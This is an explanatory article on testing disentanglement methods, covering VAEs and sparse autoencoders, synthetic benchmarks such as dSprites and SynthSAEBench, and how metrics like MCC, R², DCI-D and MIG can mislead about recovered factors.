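# Testing disentanglement methods on synthetic data and judging imperfect results on real data

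## What does it mean to disentangle a representation?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe complicated data with a short list of separate, meaningful quantities. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, but a person could convey most of what matters in it by naming the objects, their positions and the lighting. A disentanglement method searches for this kind of description, often without labels. Researchers first developed these methods mainly for images. More recently, they have applied related methods to neural networks themselves as part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs.

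Researchers usually assume that data arise in two steps. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a process that first draws values for a few underlying variables, such as the positions of objects in a scene, and then produces the observation from those values. Each of these variables is a true factor. An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a list of numbers. The list is the representation of that observation, and each number in it is a code.

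### One disc, three representations

Suppose a program makes images of a disc on a dark background. For each image, it picks the disc's horizontal position p and brightness b independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Nothing else varies, so these are the only true factors. Research benchmarks are similar but more complex. For example, Shapes3D, which *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) uses as an illustration, has six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and camera angle.

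Now take three encoders that receive only the pixels and return two codes each.

The clean representation has one code per factor: c₁ = p and c₂ = b. Moving the disc changes c₁ and leaves c₂ alone.

The rotated representation turns the axes of the position–brightness plane by 45 degrees, giving the codes c₁ = (p + b)/√2 and c₂ = (b − p)/√2. It loses no information, since p = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and b = (c₁ + c₂)/√2. But neither code represents position or brightness alone. For example, c₂ = 0 means only that position and brightness are equal, which is true of both a dim disc on the left and a bright disc on the right.

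In the nearly clean representation, c₁ = p + 0.1b and c₂ = b, so the first code is mostly position with a little brightness mixed in.

A representation is disentangled when each code follows one true factor and does not respond to the others. It is entangled when its codes mix several factors, even if no information is lost. The clean representation is disentangled and the rotated one is thoroughly entangled. The nearly clean one suffers from leakage, meaning that a code assigned to one factor carries information about another, or influences it. Brightness accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance of c₁. The leak also affects the image that results from editing the codes. Because p = c₁ − 0.1c₂, raising the "brightness" code c₂ by 1 while holding c₁ fixed brightens the disc and also shifts it 0.1 to the left.

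Correlation between codes is a poor measure of disentanglement. The two rotated codes have zero correlation, while the two nearly clean codes have a correlation of about 0.1, so choosing the less correlated pair would mean choosing the worse representation.

The definition above follows common usage, but the field has never settled on a formal one, as Locatello and colleagues noted in 2019. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) separates two properties that people often conflate. Modularity means each code responds to only one factor. Compactness means each factor is stored in as few codes as possible, ideally one. An encoder that returned position once and brightness twice would be modular but not compact. Compactness may not always be desirable, because an angle stored as a single number jumps when it passes a full turn, whereas its sine and cosine together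 vary smoothly. The definition used here requires only modularity.

### Which differences count as harmless

An encoder might return brightness first and position second, or measure position from right to left, and neither would be a mistake. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, point out that there is no reasonable way to specify the order or signs of the codes in advance. Researchers therefore state which changes they will treat as harmless, and this set of changes is called an equivalence class. The true factors are identifiable up to an equivalence class when the data and the stated assumptions determine them except for changes in that class.

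Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. Let z be the list of true factors, g the process that turns factors into observations, and f the encoder. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class G of allowed changes if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in G. In the disc example, this means running p and b through the image-making program and then the encoder, and checking whether the resulting codes are an allowed change of p and b. They list three standard classes, all of which assume as many codes as factors.

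| Equivalence class | Allowed change | Clean | Rotated | Nearly clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering with rescaling | shuffle the factors and multiply each by a nonzero number | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Invertible linear mixing | replace the factors by any weighted sums that can be undone, plus constants | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Separate nonlinear change of each code | shuffle the factors and pass each through its own smooth, reversible function | accepted | rejected | rejected |

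The nonlinear class accepts more than the table shows. For example, it accepts an encoder that returns tanh(p) and eᵇ, which bend the scales of position and brightness without mixing them. Both of the other classes reject this encoder. Invertible linear mixing accepts all three disc representations, because p and b can be recovered from each with simple arithmetic. A theorem that guarantees recovery only up to linear mixing therefore does not guarantee what any single code means. This matters for interpretability because researchers usually want to attach a meaning to one code at a time.

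A definition that allows only reordering and rescaling rejects the nearly clean representation along with the rotated one. Replacing 0.1 by 0.001 would not help, because the definition allows no error at all. Nelson and colleagues relax it by adding an error tolerance ε, so that the representation need only lie within ε of an allowed change. For the disc, the nearly clean codes are never more than 0.1 away from the clean ones, so they pass with a tolerance of 0.1. The rotated codes would need a tolerance of 1, which is half the full range of either factor. The relaxed definition can therefore distinguish the two representations, but it leaves open how large an ε is acceptable.

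### Compressing images: variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an input into codes, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. The variational autoencoder (VAE), the basis of most disentanglement methods for images, squeezes each image into a few codes and adds noise on the way. For each code the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a standard bell curve. Training maximises

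E[log p(x | c)] − β · KL(q(c | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here x is the image and c is the list of noisy codes. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding of the image. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the codes for this image, q(c | x), is from a fixed reference in which all codes are independent standard noise. For a single code it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so that the code carries no information about the image. The penalty therefore limits how much information the codes carry, and β sets its strength. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. The variant with an adjustable β, usually above 1, is called the β-VAE. After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the codes.

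*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a hypothesis for why penalizing information should separate position from brightness. Some factors matter more than others for rebuilding the pixels. Drawing a disc a few pixels out of place probably adds more reconstruction error than drawing it in a slightly wrong shade, so the best use of limited capacity is to transmit position precisely and brightness roughly. But the encoder adds noise to each code separately. If the codes are rotated mixtures of the two factors, noise in either code blurs position and brightness equally. The network can give the factors different precision only if it gives them separate codes.

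Burgess and colleagues tested part of this idea on images of small shapes, using a simplified model that received the true factors directly. During training they steadily raised its information budget from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the shape's location. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The factors do seem to differ in value, as the hypothesis requires. But at the smallest budgets, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares. The argument doesn't explain why the codes for two equally valuable factors would line up with horizontal and vertical rather than with the two diagonals.

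The same researchers also trained full models on images much like the disc's, of a blurry blob that varied in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four codes, and in places a small change in a code moved the blob a long way. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two codes, and the blob moved smoothly as they changed. High values of β often make the rebuilt images less faithful. No choice of β removes the need for assumptions, because Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone cannot determine the true factors.

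### Expanding activations: sparse autoencoders

In work on VAEs, the model learns a representation from scratch. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) observes that interpretability starts from a large network that is already trained. The method then takes the network's activations as input instead of an image. Activations are the numbers that the network's units (neurons) compute at one layer for a given text or picture. In this setting, a feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "this text is in French".

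Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is a rotation like the disc's, which turning the axes back would fully undo. Another is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can work. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere with one another. When one is active, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, this seldom causes problems. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of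 the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Two features, each switched on independently with probability q, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second errs only when both are on, because they cancel. With q = 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the explained variance (the share of a feature's variation that the reconstruction reproduces) is 99 per cent. A linear decoder explains at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are. No rotation can undo superposition, because there are more features than axes to align them with. A method that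 gives each feature its own code therefore needs more codes than the layer has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies them. In *Towards monosemanticity*, for instance, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, set out, with the symbols slightly simplified, an SAE takes a list of activations a and computes

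codes: c = σ(W(a − b) + e)

reconstruction: â = Dc + b

loss: ‖a − â‖² + λS(c) + αL_aux.

W is the encoder matrix, and b and e are learned offsets. The function σ sets many codes to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction in activation space, and the columns form the SAE's dictionary. The reconstruction is a sum of a few of these directions, each weighted by its code. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and, through S(c), the use of many codes at once. In the standard version, S(c) is the sum of the codes' absolute values, and λ sets its weight. The popular TopK version drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest codes for each input. The last term, which some versions omit, discourages codes that are zero for every input.

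This loss has no term for the features the network uses. If two features always occurred together at the same strength, a single code for their sum would reconstruct the activations just as well and would be sparser. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes more generally that several sparse decompositions can reach a similar loss, so accurate reconstruction and sparse codes do not guarantee recovering the network's features up to reordering and rescaling.

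### Knowing when the answer is right

The word "latent" has different meanings in this literature. Locatello and colleagues use it for the true factors, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it for the units of an SAE, which are codes. Burgess and colleagues use it for both, writing of "latent generative factors" and "latent units". Carbonneau and colleagues use "code" for the whole list of numbers. *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a post from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, argues for keeping "feature" separate from the units of an SAE. The distinction matters because using one word for both the concept and the unit implicitly assumes that the method has worked.

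It is hard to tell whether disentanglement has worked, because checking requires comparing the codes with the true factors. This is easy for the disc, because the program recorded p and b for every image. Nobody has such a record for a language model, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that recovery of the true concepts is impossible to evaluate without access to them. Researchers can still measure seed dependence, the differences between training runs that differ only in their random starting values or data order. If two runs disagree beyond harmless changes, at least one of them has missed the true factors. Agreement doesn't show that either run found them, since both could return the rotated disc. Researchers can therefore check a method's correctness only where they already know the true factors, which they don't for the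 networks they want to interpret.

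## How is a method scored against known factors, and when does the score mislead?

In most disentanglement benchmarks, as in the disc example, a program makes each image and records its true factors, but the benchmarks use richer data.

### Datasets that come with their factors

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) offered *dSprites* as a "unit test" for disentanglement methods. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset contains every combination exactly once, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The official list includes colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.

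Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, built a similar grid for Shapes3D. Its 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 camera angles give 480,000 images. Tonnaer, who used both datasets in a thesis, points out that shape is a category and that hue, like rotation in dSprites, is cyclic, so the two ends of its scale meet. Such factors cause problems for any score that relies on correlation.

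Some benchmarks contain photographs. For SmallNORB, Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, photographed 50 toys under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 directions. The toys belong to five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. Each category has ten toys, so if a researcher scores only the category, no factor records the differences between those ten. Cars3D is a set of car images whose factors are the car model and the camera's elevation and direction. MPI3D includes real images of a robotic arm.

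When a researcher draws images uniformly at random from a complete grid, the factors are independent, so knowing the floor colour doesn't help predict the camera angle. Not every test keeps them independent. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, generated 200,000 images of a teapot and drew its two viewing angles and its amounts of red, green and blue independently. They then removed certain combinations to test models on unfamiliar ones. This cut the training set from 160,000 images to 142,927 and made the factors slightly dependent.

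Researchers can also add variation that they do not count as a factor. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) made versions of dSprites with randomly coloured shapes, with noisy backgrounds, and with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape.

Text needs a different kind of generator. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, made two datasets. In YNOC, every sentence gives a person's occupation, and the factors are year (10 values), name (40), occupation (20) and city (30). With three sentence templates, that makes 720,000 sentences. POS uses parts of speech as factors, with at most five words for each, and has about 2.9 million sentences in 16 simple structures and 279 complex ones. Many of these sentences have no adjective or adverb, so some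 factors have no value, which never happens in the image grids. Zhang and colleagues left meaning out of POS because they expected a semantic factor to need several codes at once and had no suitable metric for that.

### The test, step by step

The procedure is nearly the same for all of these datasets. For the disc it would run as follows.

1. Draw values for the true factors, say p = 0.4 and b = −0.2.
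2. Render an image from these values, and store the values separately.
3. Repeat this many times, and train the method on the images alone.
4. Pass images through the trained encoder and store the codes.
5. Compare the table of codes with the table of factors.

Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten codes. They computed most scores from 10,000 images and used another 5,000 for testing when a metric involved training a predictor. When they repeated the calculation, scores from 10,000 images were fairly stable, much more so than scores from 100 images.

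Extra codes need not count against a method. When there are more codes than factors, Eastwood and Williams expect an ideal encoder to give each factor its own code and leave the rest "dead", with no information about any factor.

The factors must stay out of step 3. A researcher who trains fifty models and keeps the one with the best score has broken this rule, because the score uses the stored factors. Locatello and colleagues argue against choosing models this way, because a user with unlabelled data could not do the same.

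### Four ways to compare codes with factors

Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Suppose the researcher scores n images, with d true factors z₁, …, z_d and m codes c₁, …, c_m.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code and averages the correlations:

MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|.

Taking the maximum makes MCC ignore the order of the codes, taking the absolute value makes it ignore their signs, and using correlation makes it ignore their scale. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC therefore tests for recovery up to reordering and rescaling. A variant with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, also accepts codes such as tanh(p) and eᵇ, so it tests for recovery within the class that allows a separate nonlinear change of each code. Neither variant handles cyclic factors correctly. A code that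 follows hue perfectly but starts halfway round the colour wheel has a correlation of only about −0.5 with the recorded hue.

R² measures how well all the codes together predict each factor:

R² = (1/d) · Σⱼ [1 − Σ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²].

The inner sums run over the images, ẑⱼ is the value of factor j predicted by a regression on the codes, and z̄ⱼ is the factor's average. With linear regression, R² is meant to measure how well the codes recover the factors, up to an invertible linear mixing.

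DCI-D comes from Eastwood and Williams, whose framework has separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train one predictor per factor and extract a table of importances, in which Rᵢⱼ says how much code i matters for predicting factor j. Each row of the table becomes a set of shares, Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, and then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ

DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ, where wᵢ is code i's share of all the importance in the table.

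A code that matters for only one factor gets Dᵢ = 1, and a code that matters equally for all factors gets 0. The weights wᵢ keep dead codes from affecting the result. With a flexible predictor, transforming each code separately by a nonlinear function doesn't lower DCI-D. Having several codes for the same factor doesn't lower it either, so DCI-D fits the definition of disentanglement used here better than MCC does.

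The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from mutual information, I(c; z), the amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the factor. For each factor it takes the code with the most information and the runner-up, and divides the difference by the factor's total uncertainty, or entropy, H:

MIG = (1/d) · Σⱼ [I(c_best; zⱼ) − I(c_second; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

Applying a reversible nonlinear function to a code leaves the exact mutual information unchanged, so the closest of the three classes is again the separate nonlinear change. In practice, researchers have to estimate the information, usually by sorting values into bins (Locatello and colleagues used 20), and the result depends on the bins. MIG falls when two codes share a factor but, unlike DCI-D, not when one code holds two factors. For example, with two on–off factors, z₁ and z₂, the first code could equal 2z₁ + z₂ while the second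 carries no information. The MIG is then a perfect 1 because each factor has exactly one informative code, even though the first code mixes both factors and its DCI-D would be 0.

### One leak, several scores

Now suppose each of the disc's two codes contains a little of the other factor, so that c₁ = p + 0.1b and c₂ = b + 0.1p. The factors are independent and have equal variance, so the other factor again supplies about 1 per cent of each code's variance. The table compares this representation with the one rotated by 45 degrees. The clean representation would score 1 throughout the table.

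| Metric | Both codes leak 0.1 | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| R² (linear regression) | 1 | 1 |
| DCI-D, importance by share of variance | 0.92 | 0 |
| DCI-D, importance by regression weight | 0.56 | 0 |
| MIG (20 bins) | at most 0.79 | 0 |

The correlation between p and its leaky code is 1/√1.01, or 0.995. R² is 1 in both columns because both representations are invertible linear mixtures. For DCI-D, shares of 99 and 1 per cent give 1 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01, which is about 0.92. The leak lowers the correlation by only 0.005 but lowers DCI-D by about 0.08, because entropy rises steeply when a share first moves away from zero.

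The two rows for DCI-D differ only in how they define importance. A linear regression that predicts p has to subtract the leak, so it gives c₁ a weight of about 1 and c₂ a weight of about −0.1. In absolute size, the second weight is a tenth of the first, although the leak's share of the variance is only a hundredth. The shares of importance become 91 and 9 per cent, and the score drops to 0.56. Both conventions are reasonable. Eastwood and Williams used the size of the regression weights in one version and random forests, which average many decision trees, in another. On their teapot images, switching from the linear version to forests raised the score of the same β-VAE codes from 0.66 to 0.90 and that of principal component analysis from 0.29 to 0.50.

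A threshold such as 0.95 defines a tolerance for leakage only once the metric is named. A rule that accepts anything above 0.95 would pass the leaky codes under MCC, reject them under DCI-D, and pass even the rotated codes under R². With two factors and the same leak in both codes, a leak of 0.33, far more than the 0.1 above, gives an MCC of 0.95 but a DCI-D of about 0.54 by share of variance. No rotation of two independent factors with equal variance can lower MCC below 0.71, so a score of 0.7 on such data is close to the worst that a rotation can produce.

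### What earlier reviews had found

Metrics can disagree about which model is more disentangled. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled. Their MIG scores were 0.66 and 0.33, but their DCI-D scores were 0.77 and 0.94, which reverses the ranking. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of Cars3D and SmallNORB and ranked them with many metrics. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some ran in opposite directions, so two people tuning the same model with different metrics would have chosen different settings.

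With a trained model, it is unclear whether the model or the metric is at fault, so Carbonneau and colleagues also scored representations that they wrote down directly. One metric fixes a factor, measures how much each code varies, and uses a classifier to identify the fixed factor. It gave a perfect score even when each code was an equal mixture of two factors. The linear version of DCI-D gave pure noise a score above 0.3, with 20,000 samples. The regression weights were tiny, but DCI-D converts them into shares, which removes their absolute size. Zhang and colleagues instead tested six metrics on ideal codes for four letters with 20 possible values each. MIG was 81 per cent with one code per letter and 6 per cent with two codes per letter. The score based on Eastwood and Williams stayed near 65 per cent in both cases, though the codes were not entangled in either.

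### Encoders built by hand

Joshi and colleagues turned this kind of check into a systematic study in February 2026. They sample true factors, apply a transformation they chose, and pass the resulting codes to the metric as if an encoder had produced them. Because they train no model and know exactly how entangled the codes are, they can attribute any misleading score to the metric. Most of their experiments use five factors and 1,000 samples, with results averaged over five random seeds.

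They focus on MCC, R² and DCI-D, and especially on MCC because researchers rely on it most. Of the 62 papers they reviewed from two fields that study identifiability, 25 mainly used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. None used MIG or T-MEX, a newer test based on conditional independence.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A metric can be wrong for the setting, which more data will not fix, or it can be correct with unlimited data but give inflated scores when there are few samples. Three of their four tests concern the first kind.

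#### Correlated factors

Benchmarks draw factors independently, but many identifiability theorems allow them to be correlated. Suppose two factors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and that each code contains its own factor plus ε times the other. The derivation by Joshi and colleagues gives, for these two factors,

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For the same encoder with heavy mixing (ε = 0.5), MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.94 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.99 when it is 0.9. When the factors move together, a code that follows one also follows the other, so its correlation with a factor no longer shows whether it captures that factor alone or a mixture. In experiments, MCC for entangled encoders reached 0.97.

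They state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. The rotated disc is an exception because its second code is the difference between the two factors, which correlates less with either factor as they become more alike. If p and b had a correlation of 0.9, MCC for the rotated codes would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. Most mixtures contain no such exact difference, so the warning holds for them, but whether correlation raises or lowers MCC depends on the mixture.

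On data where the factors have a correlation of 0.9, the mixed code does track its factor closely, so MCC is arguably not wrong there. The score misleads when someone changes one factor and leaves the other alone, or applies the encoder to data with a different correlation. A researcher who wants to attach a meaning to a code usually cares about those cases.

DCI-D errs in the other direction. It separates clean from mixed encoders but falls to nearly zero for the entangled encoders in this experiment, so a representation that keeps all the information scores about the same as one that keeps none. The correlation doesn't affect R², which Joshi and colleagues recommend for correlated factors. But R² is stable because it scores every invertible linear mixture of the factors as highly as the factors themselves, so it can't support a claim about a single code.

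Joshi and colleagues measure entanglement by the condition number of the mixing matrix, and they fault MCC for varying with the correlation more than with this number. Their choice of measure is open to objection, because the condition number measures how unevenly a mixture stretches space, not how much it mixes the factors. The disc's 45-degree rotation mixes the factors but has the lowest possible condition number, 1. The formula above doesn't depend on the condition number, so the main finding still holds.

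#### Missing factors

An encoder can also omit factors. Joshi and colleagues tested encoders that recovered only some of ten factors, but recovered those perfectly. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because their version averages only over the pairs it can match. When the factors were independent, R² was close to the fraction of factors retained, as one would hope.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI-D. In its summary and a proof in the appendix, the score stays perfect as factors disappear, but in its description of the experiment, the score declines steadily. The treatment of importance may explain this. The proof assumes that a missing factor has no importance for any code, so it drops out of the weighted average. Some software instead scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the factor is unpredictable. With this scaling, if five of ten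 factors were missing and their importance was spread evenly over the five codes, DCI-D would be only about 0.35. Anyone who reports DCI-D should therefore also report R² and say how the importances were scaled.

An encoder can leave out a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the others. In one version of the test, the second factor was the cube of the first, and R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 when the encoder dropped the second. This requires a nonlinear predictor, since for normally distributed values a straight line explains only 60 per cent of the variance of a cube. But with a nonlinear predictor, R² can also be high when the encoder's outputs are nonlinear mixtures of the factors, because the predictor can undo these as well as linear mixtures. In another version, one factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance,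 and no metric correctly showed that the encoder had lost no information.

Redundant factors can also lower the score of a perfect encoder. If one factor is the cube of another, the code for either one can predict both, so DCI-D counts each code as shared between the two factors. In the experiments, this drop was largest when there were few factors, and adding samples did not remove it.

#### More codes than factors

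A sparse autoencoder usually has thousands of codes, and nobody knows how many true factors there are. Joshi and colleagues varied the ratio of codes to factors while keeping the kind of representation fixed. Every metric stayed stable when the extra codes were rescaled duplicates of clean ones, but other arrangements produced errors that grew with the ratio.

A disentangled representation can encode each factor in several codes, such as an angle in its sine and cosine. MCC scores these representations too low because it matches each factor with only one code, and the sine alone doesn't fully determine the angle. MCC was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and about 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D stayed near the correct score of 1.

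With linear mixtures, DCI-D was the metric that went wrong. Its score for a thoroughly entangled encoder rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the ratio of codes to factors increased from 1.5 to 10. This is probably because some of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor, and the predictor can rely on those. The score then describes the few codes the predictor picked rather than the typical code, which is a serious problem for an interpretability researcher who plans to examine thousands of codes one at a time.

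At a ratio of 2, with 20 factors and 1,600 samples, the metrics did separate entangled from disentangled encoders. The problem is therefore comparing scores between models with different numbers of codes. A DCI-D of 0.8 may describe very different representations in a model with 50 codes and a model with 5. Joshi and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, along with a control that has as many codes as factors.

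#### What noise scores

A null encoder returns random numbers unrelated to the image, so ideally it would score 0. With a finite sample, its MCC is above 0 because MCC uses the best match among many codes, and some codes will correlate with a factor by luck. Joshi and colleagues estimate that, with m codes and n samples, a null encoder's MCC is at least roughly √(2 ln m / n) when there are many more codes than factors. R² stayed near zero in all their tests because they measured it on data held out from the regression. DCI-D rose moderately when there were few samples.

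Their most striking figure is an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise, with half as many codes as samples. They conclude that the ratio m/n governs the false score and that MCC is unreliable once the ratio reaches 0.1. But their own formula depends on m and n separately:

| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
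| 4,096 | 300 | 14 | 0.24 |

The paper doesn't state the sample size behind 0.83. The theoretical values printed next to its results fit ten codes and sample sizes of 100, 50, 20 and 10, which would mean the score came from about 20 samples. But 0.83 is hard to explain even with a sample that small. For normally distributed noise and 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages about 0.42, and one-to-one matching can only lower the mean. Ten codes would reach 0.83 by chance only if they were scored on no more than about five samples. The figure is therefore unreliable as a typical score for noise at that ratio of codes to samples. With 500 codes and 1,000 samples, which is the same ratio, noise would score about 0.1.

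The threshold of 0.1 is therefore too strict for some large representations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model with 4,096 activations per input and a few hundred samples. With 300 samples, the formula gives 0.24. That is worth subtracting mentally from a reported score, but a reader would not mistake it for success.

The formula is unreliable for sparse autoencoders because it assumes that chance correlations behave like normal noise, and correlations between sparse codes and sparse factors may not. Suppose each of 4,096 codes is active on one random input out of 300, and a factor is also active on only one. About 14 of the codes will be active on exactly that input, and each will have a correlation of 1 with the factor. A safer way to find the null score is to shuffle the real codes across inputs, which keeps each code equally sparse but breaks its link to the factors.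 The study's hand-built tests don't settle how the metrics behave here, since Joshi and colleagues exclude discrete factors, and many of the concepts that people look for in language models are either present or absent.

### What to state with a score

The equivalence class up to which the factors can be recovered should be established before choosing a metric, because it determines which metric is relevant. Eastwood and Williams gave an early example in which the images depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation. No method can then recover the factors better than up to a rotation. DCI-D depends on which arbitrary rotation training produced, so a low score would not be evidence against the method.

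A report should also give the numbers of samples, codes and factors, the score of a null encoder with those same numbers, and whether the factors were independent. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC mostly settled by 100 samples, while DCI-D needed about 500. The reader also needs the type of predictor and the definition of importance for DCI-D, and the number of bins for MIG.

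For a model trained on Shapes3D, a usable statement might be: "The model's ten codes score a Pearson MCC of 0.93 against six independent factors on 10,000 images, measuring recovery up to reordering and rescaling. Random codes score 0.02." Without these details, 0.93 could also come from the half-strength mixture above, scored on two factors with a correlation of 0.4.

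## What have tests on synthetic activations shown about sparse autoencoders?

Language models have no counterpart to Shapes3D, so researchers create synthetic activations to test SAEs against known features. They choose a direction for each feature, decide which features are active, add up the directions of the active features and train an SAE on the sums.

The approach goes back to the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network learned how to arrange the features. Most later studies of SAEs dropped the network and specified the feature directions directly. Researchers then know the true directions exactly, but they can't learn from this setup how a network would arrange its features. Toy networks also need careful checking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a run with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no feature needs to share a dimension.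 When each feature was absent from 99 per cent of inputs, 82 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition because the network had not trained for long enough.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that many synthetic tests used fewer than ten independent features, and that each paper built its own test. In February 2026 they released SynthSAEBench, a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

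1. *Directions.* For each feature, the program draws a random vector and scales it to length 1. A short optimization then pushes the directions slightly apart, but on average a feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction).
2. *On or off.* Feature i has a firing probability pᵢ, which falls from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. For every activation, the program draws one number per feature from a standard bell curve and switches feature i on if its number exceeds τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For pᵢ = 0.1 the threshold is 1.28. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to come on together, although each keeps its own overall rate.
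3. *Strength.* An active feature gets the strength cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢε), where ε is fresh random noise. The average strength μᵢ falls from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones.
4. *Parents and children.* The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children. It switches a child off whenever its parent is off. If several siblings are on, it keeps one at random. It also multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength relative to the parent's average. To offset the firings lost to these rules, it raises the children's probabilities in step 2.
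5. *Sum.* The activation is a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a small fixed offset.

An average activation contains 34 active features. The typical activation length is 28, which matches that of activations in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The standard procedure trains an SAE on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

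The recommended SAE has 4,096 codes, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer codes than the model has features. At best, therefore, 4,096 features each get a clean code and the rest get none.

### What the benchmark found

The benchmark scores directions and firings separately. Its MCC compares directions, unlike the version in the previous section, which correlates values. It pairs each code's decoder column with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines. Random directions would score about 0.15. To score firings, the benchmark treats each code as a detector of the feature whose direction is closest to its decoder column. Precision is the share of the code's firings that occur when the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances during which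 the code fires, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs, with 15 to 45 active codes per input and five seeds per setting. The designs were the standard SAE, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. JumpReLU sets a code to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. BatchTopK keeps the largest codes across a batch of inputs, so the number of active codes can vary between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from nested sets of codes, here the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Matching Pursuit picks codes one at a time and subtracts what each explains before picking the next.

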